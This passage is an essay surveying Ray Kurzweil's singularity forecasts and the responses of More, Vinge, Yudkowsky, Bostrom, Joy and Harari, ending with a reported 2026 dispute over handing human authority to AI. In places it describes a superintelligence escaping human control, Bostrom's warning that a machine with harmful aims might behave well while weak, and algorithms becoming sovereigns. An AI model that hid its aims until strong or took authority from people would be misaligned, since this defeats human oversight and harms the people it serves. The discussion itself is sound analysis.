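Kurzweil's pill regimen makes sense if you accept his idea of bridges. Someone who dies a year too early misses every later treatment, so even a small chance of surviving one more year could be a chance at centuries of life. But this reasoning makes almost any pill look worth taking, even without good evidence for it. Kurzweil can't learn much from his own survival either, since nobody knows how he would have done without the pills.

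In the 2009 documentary *Transcendent Man*, quoted in The Paris Review, Kurzweil also says, "I do plan to bring back my father." His father, Fredric, left 50 boxes of letters, music, bills and other papers. Kurzweil envisions an AI sending nanorobots to the grave to recover DNA, and others into his own brain and those of anyone else who remembers Fredric, to collect their memories. The AI would use the papers, DNA and memories to build a program that talks and reacts as Fredric did. Kurzweil accepts that one can argue the program would not be his father, but he thinks it could be more like Fredric than Fredric himself would be if he were still alive.

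A modest version of this exists in Fredbot, a chatbot for which Kurzweil's daughter Amy gathered and digitised thousands of Fredric's documents. Stanford Magazine describes it in a review of her book *Artificial*. In the podcast episode *Simulation = Memory + Emotion*, she explained that the program interprets a question and searches her grandfather's writings for an answer, and that a lot is there and a lot is missing.

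The missing material is a serious problem for the larger plan. An identical twin would have the same DNA, letters contain only what Fredric chose to write down, and other people's memories record how he seemed to them. Nothing preserves the thoughts he kept to himself. The claim that the program would be more like Fredric than he would be himself is plausible only if the program is compared with the man his family remembers, because a living Fredric would have changed by now. Kurzweil says that dying too soon himself "would be a setback". If that happens, he intends to leave instructions for robots to sort through his belongings and scan his frozen body.

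### From the capillaries to the cloud

The plan for the mind uses the same robots. In a talk called *The Singularity* (2001), Kurzweil described sending billions of them through the brain's capillaries, without surgery, to communicate with nearby neurons. To create virtual reality, the robots would block the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin and replace them with signals from an artificial scene. People could also transmit their sensations and emotions for others to experience.

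He thought the more important use was to extend thinking. A single cable between a brain and a computer would be too narrow, so he wanted machine intelligence in contact with the brain at billions of points. That would give a person a million times the hundred trillion connections of an ordinary brain. In his 2024 book, he applies this idea to the neocortex. If the neocortex is a hierarchy, with more abstract ideas at higher levels, virtual levels running in the cloud could be added on top, allowing ideas that no unaided brain could form. The hardware would also be faster, since neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and chips at several billion.

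In Kurzweil's plan, the biological part of a mind stays the same size while the digital part keeps growing. If the digital part starts at a thousandth of the size of the biological part and doubles every year, the rate Kurzweil assumed in 2005, its share of the whole mind rises from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent in ten years, and to 99.9 per cent in another ten. In 2005 he reassured readers that the singularity would come through many small steps, each seemingly harmless. But in the 2024 book he expects the digital part to be thousands of times larger from the start, so someone who connected their brain to the cloud would go straight to 99.9 per cent.

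Hardware on that scale is easier to achieve than the connection to the brain. Based on Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 and his current doubling time, $1,000 would buy a thousand brains' worth of computing around 2036, within the decade he names. But anyone with a phone can already reach a data centre far more powerful than a brain, and nobody counts the data centre as part of that person's mind. The plan therefore depends on the connection. Kurzweil partly blurs the difference between using a computer and having it as part of one's mind when he tells Big Think that his phone "may as well be" in his body and brain, though he has also called phones a barrier that slows our access to AI.

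His descriptions of the robots have also changed. In 2001 he said they would be the size of blood cells, but at MIT in 2025 he called them "the size of molecules", according to MIT News. A red blood cell is thousands of times wider than a small molecule, and a machine has to be large enough to hold the parts that do its computing and signalling.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company working on a simpler idea. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would use them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The particles contain no computer and are controlled from outside. The company has raised $27 million and is doing some experiments on mice, but the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. In 2001 Kurzweil had said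 that animal experiments already demonstrated the basic feasibility of his own proposal.

### Six epochs, and why he calls the result human

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with a new way of storing and processing information. The first was the epoch of atoms and chemistry, and the second brought life, whose designs are stored in DNA. In the third, animals evolved brains, which could hold information gathered within a lifetime. In the fourth, humans built technology that stores information outside the body, from papyrus to hard drives. In the fifth, human thought merges with that technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as densely as possible.

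Kurzweil places us in the fourth epoch. He says in his 2024 book that we will reach the fifth when a machine passes the Turing test by holding a text conversation that judges cannot tell from a person's. He told Big Think that the fifth epoch also requires the nanotechnology to put such intelligence inside our bodies, which fits the epoch's definition better.

The sixth epoch goes furthest beyond what his computing charts can support. In 2005 he expected civilisation to reach the limits of computing in the solar system within this century and then move outward. He thought our intelligence could fill the universe within a couple of centuries if wormholes offered a way round the speed of light. Otherwise, crossing our own galaxy alone would take about 100,000 years.

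Kurzweil thinks his epochs show the purpose of human life as well as classify the past, though the first four would look the same if the fifth never came. He calls evolution a spiritual process because he thinks it moves towards the unlimited intelligence, creativity and love that religions ascribe to God. He defines humans as the species that seeks to go beyond its limitations and succeeds, so merging with a machine is typically human by his definition. He repeated the argument in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), saying that AI "did not come from Mars" and that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans".

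Under this definition, no enhancement can make us stop being human, however much it changes us. Kurzweil uses "human" here for what transhumanists call posthuman. The definition also doesn't help people work out whether they will survive the process. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted alongside Kurzweil in Fortune, warns that people who enhance themselves radically may end their own lives without knowing it.

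### His answer to the fear of machine rule

The merger is also Kurzweil's answer to the fear that machines will take over. If AI becomes an extension of people, there will be no separate party to take over. When a professor at MIT asked him in 2009 whether humans would become obsolete, he replied that they could if they failed to extend themselves with technology. But he expected a combined civilisation in which nobody could put "humans on the right and machines on the left". The New Republic's *The Prophet* interprets his whole career as a futurist as an attempt to correct the image of AI as an external enemy, like the murderous computer HAL in the film *2001*.

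The dates leave a gap in this answer. Kurzweil expects machines to match people by 2029, but he expects them to connect to the brain only in the 2030s and the full merger to come in 2045. For at least several years, capable machines would exist without people being part of them. In his 2005 text, an imaginary questioner asks what would protect us from a hostile AI, and Kurzweil answers that it would have to be a more intelligent AI. The questioner objects that the more intelligent AI might also be hostile. Kurzweil replies that the more advanced civilisation always prevails and refers readers to a strategy in his book. His reply offers little reassurance if the more advanced civilisation is the hostile one.

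In 2001 Kurzweil said that to people who refuse enhancement, machines would seem like "transcendent servants" that met all their needs using a tiny fraction of the machines' mental effort. These people would rely on the goodwill of minds they could neither understand nor overrule. He also wrote that year that progress would "literally get out of our control". In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI".

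Kurzweil can reconcile this with the merger if "we" means unenhanced people. Even then, enhanced people could fight one another or mistreat everybody else, with far greater powers than before. He writes in the 2024 book that our survival is in question if we fail to manage the technology. The merger removes only the danger of a contest that pits all humans against all machines, and only once it has happened.

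### What the plan needs besides faster computers

Computing could keep getting cheaper on schedule and the plan could still fail. It also needs the following claims to be true, and each can be tested:

- By the end of the 2020s, simulations predict the effects of new drugs well enough for regulators to accept them in place of at least some human trials.
- By about 2032, people who take the best available care of themselves have, on average, as many years left at 71 as they had at 70.
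- During the 2030s, robots small enough for the bloodstream carry out a programmed task in living patients, such as controlling insulin, for years and without serious harm.
- In the same decade, such devices enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and both read and write signals at a very large number of neurons.
- A person with this connection can solve problems that the same person cannot solve with the same AI on a phone. Otherwise the cloud is a tool that they consult and not an addition to their mind.
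- These treatments fall in price as phones did, within years of their introduction.
- By the mid-2040s, a stored copy of a mind responds to new situations as the original person does. Kurzweil agrees that whether the copy would be that person is a question for philosophy, which no such test can settle.

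## Transhumanists and singularity theorists who disagree with Kurzweil

Several thinkers close to Kurzweil accept part of his case and reject the rest. Max More, the founder of extropianism, fully shares Kurzweil's goal of remaking people with technology. Danaylov's *Transhumanist Philosopher Max More* (2011) quotes More's statement that "The future belongs to posthumanity", along with Kurzweil's praise for More's "well-grounded science futurism". But in their written dialogue, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More declined to endorse Kurzweil's forecast.

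Max More expected a "surge", a change from human to posthuman that would be very fast by historical standards but would happen in stages, with different people at different stages at the same time. He thought very long lives would probably come before superhuman intelligence. He allowed that a single machine might far outpace everyone else, but thought superhuman intelligence was more likely to grow out of computer networks and their users, or out of ever closer links between people and computers.

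Kurzweil was happy with the word "surge", which suits an exponential curve. He also showed More that a small change in the assumptions makes growth become infinite in a finite time. Suppose that computing power per dollar and spending on computing both grow in proportion to knowledge, W. Total computing then grows as W², and with the constants left out, knowledge grows at the rate W² + 1. The solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite when t reaches π/2. As with Moravec's equations, Kurzweil assumed that real progress would stop short of infinity.

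### More's brakes

More placed the singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. As Kurzweil pointed out, that is only about five years from 2045. Their larger disagreement was about whether anyone can calculate a date. In More's view, Kurzweil's curves might describe how fast people invent things but not how fast inventions change the world. Businesses used computers for decades before productivity figures showed much effect, in the mid-1990s, because companies first had to reorganise around them. As a business adviser, More had seen customer-relations software projects fail even though the software worked, because the companies had not changed their procedures or their employees' incentives. He guessed that such obstacles might delay the singularity by two years or by twenty.

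Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had not affected the underlying trends. He added that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last, and that companies that could not change would lose to those that could. He also argued that slow parts of society need not hold back fast ones, since some people still plough with oxen and this has not slowed Intel down.

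The reply works for chips, because Intel can improve them without the ploughman's cooperation, but less well for medicine, which has to wait for clinical trials. More also worried that programming tools were improving slowly, and Kurzweil's own figures support this concern. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. From 2002 to 2045, those rates would make programmers about 140 times as productive and the price-performance of hardware about nine trillion times as high. Kurzweil proposed to get around this by copying the brain's methods instead of inventing new ones. More thought that computers would eventually take over most programming, which would remove this limit.

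More also feared that the idea would make people passive. He knew "a distressing number" of advocates of very long life who apparently did not exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died. He called them Passive Singularitarians. Kurzweil was not passive about his own health, taking 250 pills a day, and he said he shared More's dislike of the attitude. But he also told More that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible". More thought that people were encouraged to be passive when the singularity was treated as inevitable, due on a fixed date and achieved through other people's work.

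Max More preferred to call progress highly likely rather than inevitable. The difference matters most to people affected by a local delay, such as a patient who dies because religious conservatives have held up stem cell research. Kurzweil agreed that such delays could be deadly but compared them to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He thought the controversy over stem cells had even sped up work on alternatives.

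### Vinge's other routes

Vinge had already described More's two preferred routes in 1993. He thought superhuman intelligence might arise in a computer, in a large network together with its users, through interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or through biological improvements to the brain. He called projects that build on human intelligence "intelligence amplification" (IA), and thought IA would very likely be much easier than pure AI because people are already intelligent. He suggested, for example, letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments and building devices that gave people network access anywhere.

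He was more cautious about connecting computers directly to the brain. He wrote that a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients and might not need to reach precisely chosen neurons. A link through the visual pathway might carry a million bits per second, but it would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the pathways the brain already has would be "vastly more intractable". He thought the connection might have to be in place while an embryo's brain was forming, and proposed animal experiments. Kurzweil's plan for the 2030s depends on adding such a fast channel to adult brains.

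Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would turn out to be safer than AI, but he could not conclude that it was. He warned that amplifying individuals might create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, he argued, and a machine built from scratch might be kinder. He repeated the point nine years later in an online discussion, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002). When the host, science fiction editor Gardner Dozois, said he hoped the first superhuman minds would be enhanced humans, Vinge replied that we have "so much bloody baggage" that he was not sure which human he would trust with such power. His objection to Kurzweil's idea of safety applies even if humans merge with machines on schedule.

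Vinge's view that prediction fails at the singularity rests on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind would only run faster than a human one, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Vinge still expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. In practice, he claimed that we have only analogies for such minds, which is a weaker claim than that we can say nothing about them.

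In the chat, Vinge credited Moravec with the observation that someone whose own intellect keeps improving along the curve would see no singularity. Kurzweil agreed and compared the singularity to a black hole, whose horizon looks different from inside. But he added that people would keep up only if they were not "crushed" by the change, and that this "will require merging with the technology".

### Yudkowsky's complaint

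Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was among those who sent in questions that evening. He asked how superintelligent AI could arrive in 2029 if the singularity would not begin until about 2040, much the same question Diamandis asked in 2024. Kurzweil answered that a machine that passed the Turing test would not transform history immediately. People would first have to build many more such machines, improve them into true superintelligences and combine them with nanotechnology.

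Yudkowsky found this answer bizarre. A few days later he posted a long complaint, *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), to a mailing list. He wrote that Kurzweil wanted only to predict the singularity, not influence it. If people could improve the outcome by acting, it might be bad if nobody acted, and Yudkowsky argued that Kurzweil would see this as a hole in his argument. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil's publicity probably did more good than harm, but wanted him to pay for research or urge students to take it up.

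The chat partly supports Yudkowsky's account. When a programmer asked how to help, Kurzweil said that the singularity would emerge from thousands of smaller advances and that there was no single project to join. Yudkowsky also asked what Kurzweil and Vinge would say to the first team about to build a self-improving AI. Vinge warned that arms races under time pressure would be the most likely to end in disaster. Kurzweil objected that there would be no such clear threshold, then offered "Respect your elders". But Yudkowsky went too far in saying that Kurzweil met every suggestion of influencing events with "blank incomprehension", since Kurzweil had publicly backed specific restrictions on nanotechnology in 2000.

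Yudkowsky also objected to the curve itself. He had once asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. At that rate, a year of thinking takes 32 seconds. Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. This answer is defensible, since factories and experiments do not run a million times faster, and each doubling may take more thought than the last. But for growth to stay on the same curve, the extra difficulty would have to cancel out the extra thinking almost exactly, for decades, and Kurzweil gave no reason to expect that. Yudkowsky concluded that what Kurzweil called the singularity was just ordinary technological progress, with superhuman minds as one of its products.

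### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) later generalized this disagreement by dividing thinking about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong further claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict when AI and other technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
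| Event horizon | Minds above the human level will make the future far stranger than new gadgets would | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can improve intelligence further | The feedback runs away and quickly produces superintelligence, perhaps not along a smooth curve | Good, Yudkowsky |

The three core claims are compatible and support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to forecast the year 2099 is predicting what the event horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress keeps its old pace after machines take over the research, which the intelligence explosion school denies.

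Yudkowsky did not spell out the conflict between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Anyone who says that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits is making a prediction about superhuman minds, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. The strong event horizon claim seems to be the one to reject. Yudkowsky illustrated it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. You would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know its next move, but a much weaker player could still predict that it would win.

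The strong intelligence explosion claim depends on each improvement in intelligence leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, a threshold Yudkowsky compared to that of a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 more, the process dies out after about ten improvements, including the first. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone contains more than a hundred improvements. The gap in Good's argument therefore concerns a small difference in how hard the next improvement is to find.

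In these terms, More's surge includes the core claim about accelerating change but not the strong one. Kurzweil needs the strong claim to date the singularity to 2045.

### Bostrom and Joy put the danger first

Nick Bostrom, who helped found the World Transhumanist Association, came to think that surviving superintelligence mattered more than reaching it quickly. In a 2002 paper he defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. His examples included a badly programmed superintelligence and a future in which humanity survives but can never become posthuman. His concern with catastrophe grew out of his transhumanism, because extinction would prevent a posthuman future as well as end human life.

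Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is largely about how people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. He warned that a machine with harmful aims might behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour early on would prove little. He also doubted that brain implants would get people to superintelligence before machines. He argued that a healthy person has little reason to risk brain surgery when a screen and keyboard provide most of the benefits, and that the hard part is making sense of information, not getting it into the head. Bostrom still favoured enhancement, partly because more intelligent people might be better at solving the problem of control.

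Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop some of the research altogether. He traced his worry to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, after which he read a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, whereas one robot can become many. Earlier weapons of mass destruction needed rare materials or large facilities, but a small group might be able to use these technologies with knowledge alone.

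Joy considered building defences and decided that they would be as dangerous as the threat. A swarm of nanorobots designed to protect the living world might attack it by mistake, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that we should relinquish the most dangerous technologies, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons had built on. He admitted that inspectors would find this new relinquishment harder to verify, since the technologies have obvious commercial uses.

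Kurzweil took the dangers seriously and often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology results from thousands of separate projects to make things smaller, so there is no single programme to cancel. He also argued that a ban would deprive the sick of treatments and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it.

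He accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree not to build devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Where self-copying was useful, the device would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He also proposed regulation, defences tailored to each technology and police surveillance. He cited computer viruses as an encouraging precedent, putting their damage at less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit we get from computers.

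That precedent relies on comparing average damage with average benefit, which is the wrong comparison for a device that could kill everyone in a single incident. Kurzweil had anticipated this objection, arguing that people would fight a deadly replicator much harder than they fight a computer virus. However, none of his specific measures dealt with intelligent machines, the third of Joy's technologies. For example, a central server that can stop a nanorobot from copying itself does not make an intelligent machine friendly.

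More also answered Joy, less diplomatically. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called global relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", since ageing already kills everyone one at a time. He also objected that reckless developers would ignore the fine-grained rules in Kurzweil's compromise too. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster to have the best defences. If rival countries all reason this way, they end up in the kind of arms race that Vinge thought most likely to end badly.

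In 2002 Yudkowsky criticized Kurzweil for not trying to accelerate or improve the singularity. He has since moved much closer to Joy's position. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, argues that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

### Which comes first, AI or the merger?

By Kurzweil's own dates, AI will match human intelligence some years before anyone can link a brain to the cloud. He said in the 2002 chat that AI would "necessarily soar past" us once it had matched human intelligence.

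How much the gap matters depends on which of the strong claims is right. If computing keeps doubling every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil now gives, a dollar will buy about 23 times as much of it in 2035 as in 2029, and about 4,000 times as much by 2045. That is fast, but it might leave time to notice and correct mistakes. Vinge thought it possible that the second and third generations of superhuman machines would follow within weeks, in which case a link to the brain in 2035 would come years too late. Kurzweil rejects such a sudden explosion. But if he is right, slow growth, rather than the merger, protects people between 2029 and 2035.

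In his reply to Joy, More had offered a way to close the gap. He wanted people to absorb each advance in computing as it came, through their organisations and everyday devices as well as through links to the body, and so avoid "an us-versus-them situation". This absorption can start at once. Kurzweil now often talks in the same way. In Fortune he described the AI people have already built as a way of "expanding who we are". According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, when an interviewer asked him about people losing their jobs to AI, he answered that everybody would be a lot smarter "because we're merging with AI". At other times he describes the merger as still to come. Oreskovic reports that when Kurzweil joined Subsense in September 2026, he said, "Ultimately, we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain."

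If using AI already counts as merging, there is no gap, but merging also offers little protection. Joy quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kurzweil had reprinted the passage in his book. It describes people who let machines make more and more decisions because the machines make better ones. Eventually the decisions become too complex for anyone to take back, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning. The dependence in this scenario comes from the gradual absorption that More recommended, not from an attack.

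Even if a working link arrives in time, the digital part of the connected mind, which Kurzweil expects to dwarf the biological part, may have aims of its own. Connecting a brain to it would not make those aims human, and might give the machine a new way to influence the person. So someone would have to make the AI safe before anyone could safely merge with it. Émile P. Torres, a critic of transhumanism, writes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that Silicon Valley's goal is to build an "aligned" superintelligence, one that shares its makers' aims, which would then enable them to merge with machines and upload their minds. On that plan, the merger comes only after the safety problem is solved. Sam Altman, quoted by Fortune, says he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved alignment well enough to carry on training, and asks whose values an AI would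 be aligned to.

People may merge with AI for reasons that have little to do with safety. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reproduces an account of a TED 2026 talk by D. Scott Phoenix, who predicted that most of us will hold out against a brain chip until a colleague gets one. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said. His argument is about competition between people, and it assumes that a person with a chip will also be worth more than an AI alone.

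The advantage of combining humans with computers may not last, judging by chess, where Vinge wanted to try out mixed teams. For some years, strong players working with computers could beat computers playing alone. The programs have since become so good that a human partner adds little. If other kinds of thinking follow the same pattern, a merged mind would have to compete with machines not slowed down by a biological part. Kurzweil said in the 2002 chat that "intelligence will always win out", which in that case would favor the unmerged machines.

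## Harari on upgrading humans into gods

The historian Yuval Noah Harari also thinks people are likely to merge with their machines, but he argues from the history of famine, medicine and religion rather than from trends in computer prices. His book *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, is the sequel to *Sapiens*, his bestselling history of the species. Kurzweil welcomes the merger he forecasts, while Harari thinks humanism leads people to try to upgrade themselves into gods and warns that succeeding would undo humanism. By humanism he means the belief that human feelings are the highest authority. On this view, voters' feelings decide elections, customers' feelings decide what companies make, and people consult their own feelings about how to live.

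### From famine to divinity

In *Homo deus*, Harari (2017) argues that for most of history people could do little about famine, plague and war except pray, but that in the past century they turned all three into manageable problems. More people now die from eating too much than from eating too little, he writes, and suicide kills more people than soldiers, terrorists and criminals combined. In a passage that Eliason quotes, he concludes that humanity's next targets "are likely to be immortality, happiness and divinity".

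Events since 2016 have challenged this starting point. The World Health Organization estimated that the first two years of Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths. This damages Harari's claim less than it might seem, because he said only that plagues had become manageable, and researchers had a vaccine within a year. His claim about war is weaker. In a 2017 review of the book in the New Statesman, the philosopher John Gray thought armed conflict was changing form rather than disappearing, and five years later Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

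In *The Last Days of Death*, an extract from the book published in Open Magazine, Harari explains how curing diseases leads to attacking death. People once thought that God decided when they died, he argues, but a modern doctor sees a technical problem, such as a clogged artery or a tumour, that might have a technical solution. Most doctors say they are working on only one disease, but old age is made up of such problems, and nobody who has cured cancer will refuse to work on Alzheimer's. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants a right to life without an upper age limit. Harari thinks the profits to be made and the fear of death will also make the campaign against death very hard to stop.

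The other two targets Harari describes are happiness and godlike power. He thinks lasting contentment depends more on brain chemistry than on wealth, so the pursuit of happiness leads to drugs, genetic engineering and brain stimulation. He also argues that anyone able to engineer death and pain out of the body could probably redesign organs, emotions and intelligence almost at will, the kind of power people used to ascribe to gods.

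Harari names three routes to upgrading humans into gods. Biological engineers would rewrite the genetic code and rewire the brain. He points out that fairly small biological changes separated *Homo erectus*, who made flint knives, from people who make spaceships. Cyborg engineers would join the body to machines, including the bloodstream nanorobots that Kurzweil expects. A surgeon in Stockholm could then operate in Tokyo and on a space station through instruments connected to her mind. The third route does without the organic brain and builds beings out of software, which could live on planets where even bacteria would die. Some of his evidence that cyborg engineering had begun was impressive, such as paralysed patients operating computers by thought. His example of several hundred office workers in Stockholm was less so, because the chips in their hands opened doors and worked the photocopier,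 as a key card does.

Harari said that most individuals will not pursue godhood but that humankind as a collective will. Gray's main objection is that this collective is a myth. "'Humanity' can't become God, because 'humanity' does not exist," he writes. In his view, only particular people exist, with their feuds and rival aims.

Harari's point about doctors survives the objection because it doesn't require humanity to act collectively. Each laboratory works on its own disease and each patient pays for their own treatment, and the combined effect is a campaign against death that nobody decided on. But nothing ensures that their separate efforts will produce one improved species. Gray expects governments and powerful companies to make different kinds of posthuman, and criminal cartels and religious cults to use any they can get hold of. He thinks the posthumans would fight one another like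 the Greek gods. This outcome follows more naturally from Harari's premises than a single *Homo deus* does.

In *On Homo Deus*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains instead that many of Harari's claims are too weak to dispute and that the strong ones are unsupported. Harari says, for instance, that he is predicting what humankind will try to achieve this century, not what it will achieve, and that he would be glad if readers chose differently and proved him wrong. Yet he also says the attempt will probably change the world beyond recognition within the century, and Hanson found no argument for that claim.

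Hanson also disagrees with Harari about how much anyone can foresee. Harari says that once people can redesign minds, human history will end, and that forecasts for 2100 are a waste of time because beings with different minds will make the decisions. This is close to Vinge's position. Hanson replies that we know a good deal about possible minds and how their features affect behaviour. His example is the brain emulation, a working copy of a particular person's brain in software. Because copying a worker would cost little, he expects wages to fall to subsistence, which could bring back famine and war.

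An emulation would arguably be one of Harari's non-organic beings, but Harari assumed that such beings would be intelligent without being conscious, and Hanson thinks emulations could be both. Gray also challenges Harari's assumption, arguing from Harari's own premises that if people are algorithms and are conscious, Harari needs to explain why a machine running algorithms could not be conscious too.

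Harari joked that when experts call engineered babies or human-level AI "very far away", they may mean twenty years. Hanson called this unfair, because many experts say clearly that they mean centuries. Harari has turned out to be closer on engineered babies, since the first gene-edited babies were born in China in 2018.

### A-mortal people

Kurzweil appears in *Homo Deus* alongside Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who also thinks medicine can defeat ageing. Harari reports their view that anyone with "a healthy body and a healthy bank account in 2050" will have a serious chance of cheating death ten years at a time. They would visit a clinic every decade to have their tissues regenerated, and before the next visit doctors would have invented better treatments. This idea is called longevity escape velocity, and Kurzweil now gives an earlier date for it.

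Harari uses the two men as evidence that people with money have begun to treat death as a solvable problem, and his argument hardly depends on whether they are right. Google hired Kurzweil and founded a company, Calico, to work on the problem. Google's investment arm was putting 36 per cent of a $2 billion portfolio into life sciences.

Harari calls people who stopped ageing "a-mortal" rather than immortal, because a truck or a bomb could still kill them. If accidents, violence and all other causes killed one in 2,000 of them each year, close to the present death rate of people in their twenties in western Europe, they would live another 2,000 years on average, by a rough calculation. About 40 per cent would die in the first thousand.

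Harari suspects that a-mortal people would be the most anxious in history. A trek with a one in 10,000 risk of death shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by about a day and a half. For an a-mortal trekker who could expect another 2,000 years, the loss would be 73 days.

Kurzweil's remedy for fatal accidents is the backup of the mind, whereas Harari writes that nothing could bring the a-mortals back.

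He also doubts that anyone will become a-mortal soon. He argues that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 70 in the twentieth century because fewer people died young, and that medicine has not extended the natural human lifespan by a single year. Newton lived to 84 and Michelangelo to 88 without antibiotics. Curing cancer and diabetes would get almost everyone to 90, but reaching 150 would require rebuilding basic processes of the body. So he expects "a bitter disappointment" for people who count on eternal youth in this century. He still thinks each failure will help the next generation of researchers, and he compares the prophets of immortality to the boy who cried wolf, who was eventually right.

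Even a 150-year lifespan would be disruptive. A boss of 120 might stay for another couple of decades, and Harari notes that Stalin would still have been ruling in 2016, at 138.

### Dataism and the move of authority to algorithms

Harari sees two successors to humanism, techno-humanism and Dataism. Techno-humanists still put people at the centre and want to use technology to make a superior model of them. Dataism holds that the universe consists of data flows. Miessler's *Some thoughts on dataism* quotes the book's definition, in which a thing is worth whatever it contributes to processing data. On this view, authority belongs to whatever processes data best, which need not be human.

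In *The rise of the useless class*, Harari (2017) draws on what he takes to be the scientific view that animals, including people, are algorithms shaped by natural selection. He argues that a calculation gives the same result whatever the calculator is made of, just as two beads plus two beads make four on a wooden or a plastic abacus. He concludes that there is no reason to think organic algorithms can do anything that non-organic ones will never match or surpass.

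A person's algorithms produce feelings, which humanism treats as the final authority. But if Google has enough data and computing power, it may know what you feel, and why, better than you do. In Noema's interview *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, Harari describes authority as having moved from the heavens to the human heart, and now to "the Google cloud". Nobody has to seize this authority, because people ask an algorithm which film to watch, and later what to study and whom to marry, each time because the last answer was good. He expects health benefits to overcome most people's remaining reluctance, since sensors that catch the first cancer cell will seem worth the loss of privacy. In the book he suggests that algorithms may begin as oracles, become agents and end up as sovereigns.

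The early steps are compatible with humanism, though. If a program predicts that I would be miserable as a lawyer and I believe it, my feelings still set the standard, and the program has only measured them well. Authority shifts to the program when people can no longer check its answers. Harari's best example is a bank that turns down a loan application because an algorithm rejected it. The bank cannot explain why, since it would not have needed the algorithm if it could judge for itself. He allows that the algorithms' superior wisdom may be a myth, but they would still rule if enough people believed in it.

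Harari thinks techno-humanism defeats itself because the attempt to perfect humans undoes humanism. A humanist decides by asking what she really wants. Suppose she hates her job and could take a drug that would make her love it. She doesn't want the job now but would want it after taking the drug, so asking what she wants no longer settles the matter. In a passage quoted by Chace in *Week Three*, Harari writes of the will that "we can always make it say something else".

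Harari raises a good problem, but perhaps not a fatal one. People already change their desires through education, habit and antidepressants, and they judge the changes by the desires they keep. A smoker, for example, can coherently want to stop wanting cigarettes. Harari's conclusion would hold for someone who could redesign every desire at once, because they would have none left to judge by.

Kurzweil's ideas include both techno-humanism and Dataism. His wish to bring back his father is techno-humanist, while his prediction of a sixth epoch, in which intelligence turns the universe's matter into computers, is thoroughly Dataist. In the Noema interview, Harari says that Dataism is "very close to singularity".

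### The dispute of November 2026

Ten years after the book appeared, the heads of the large AI companies argued in public about this kind of handover. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. She also collected earlier remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided worse.

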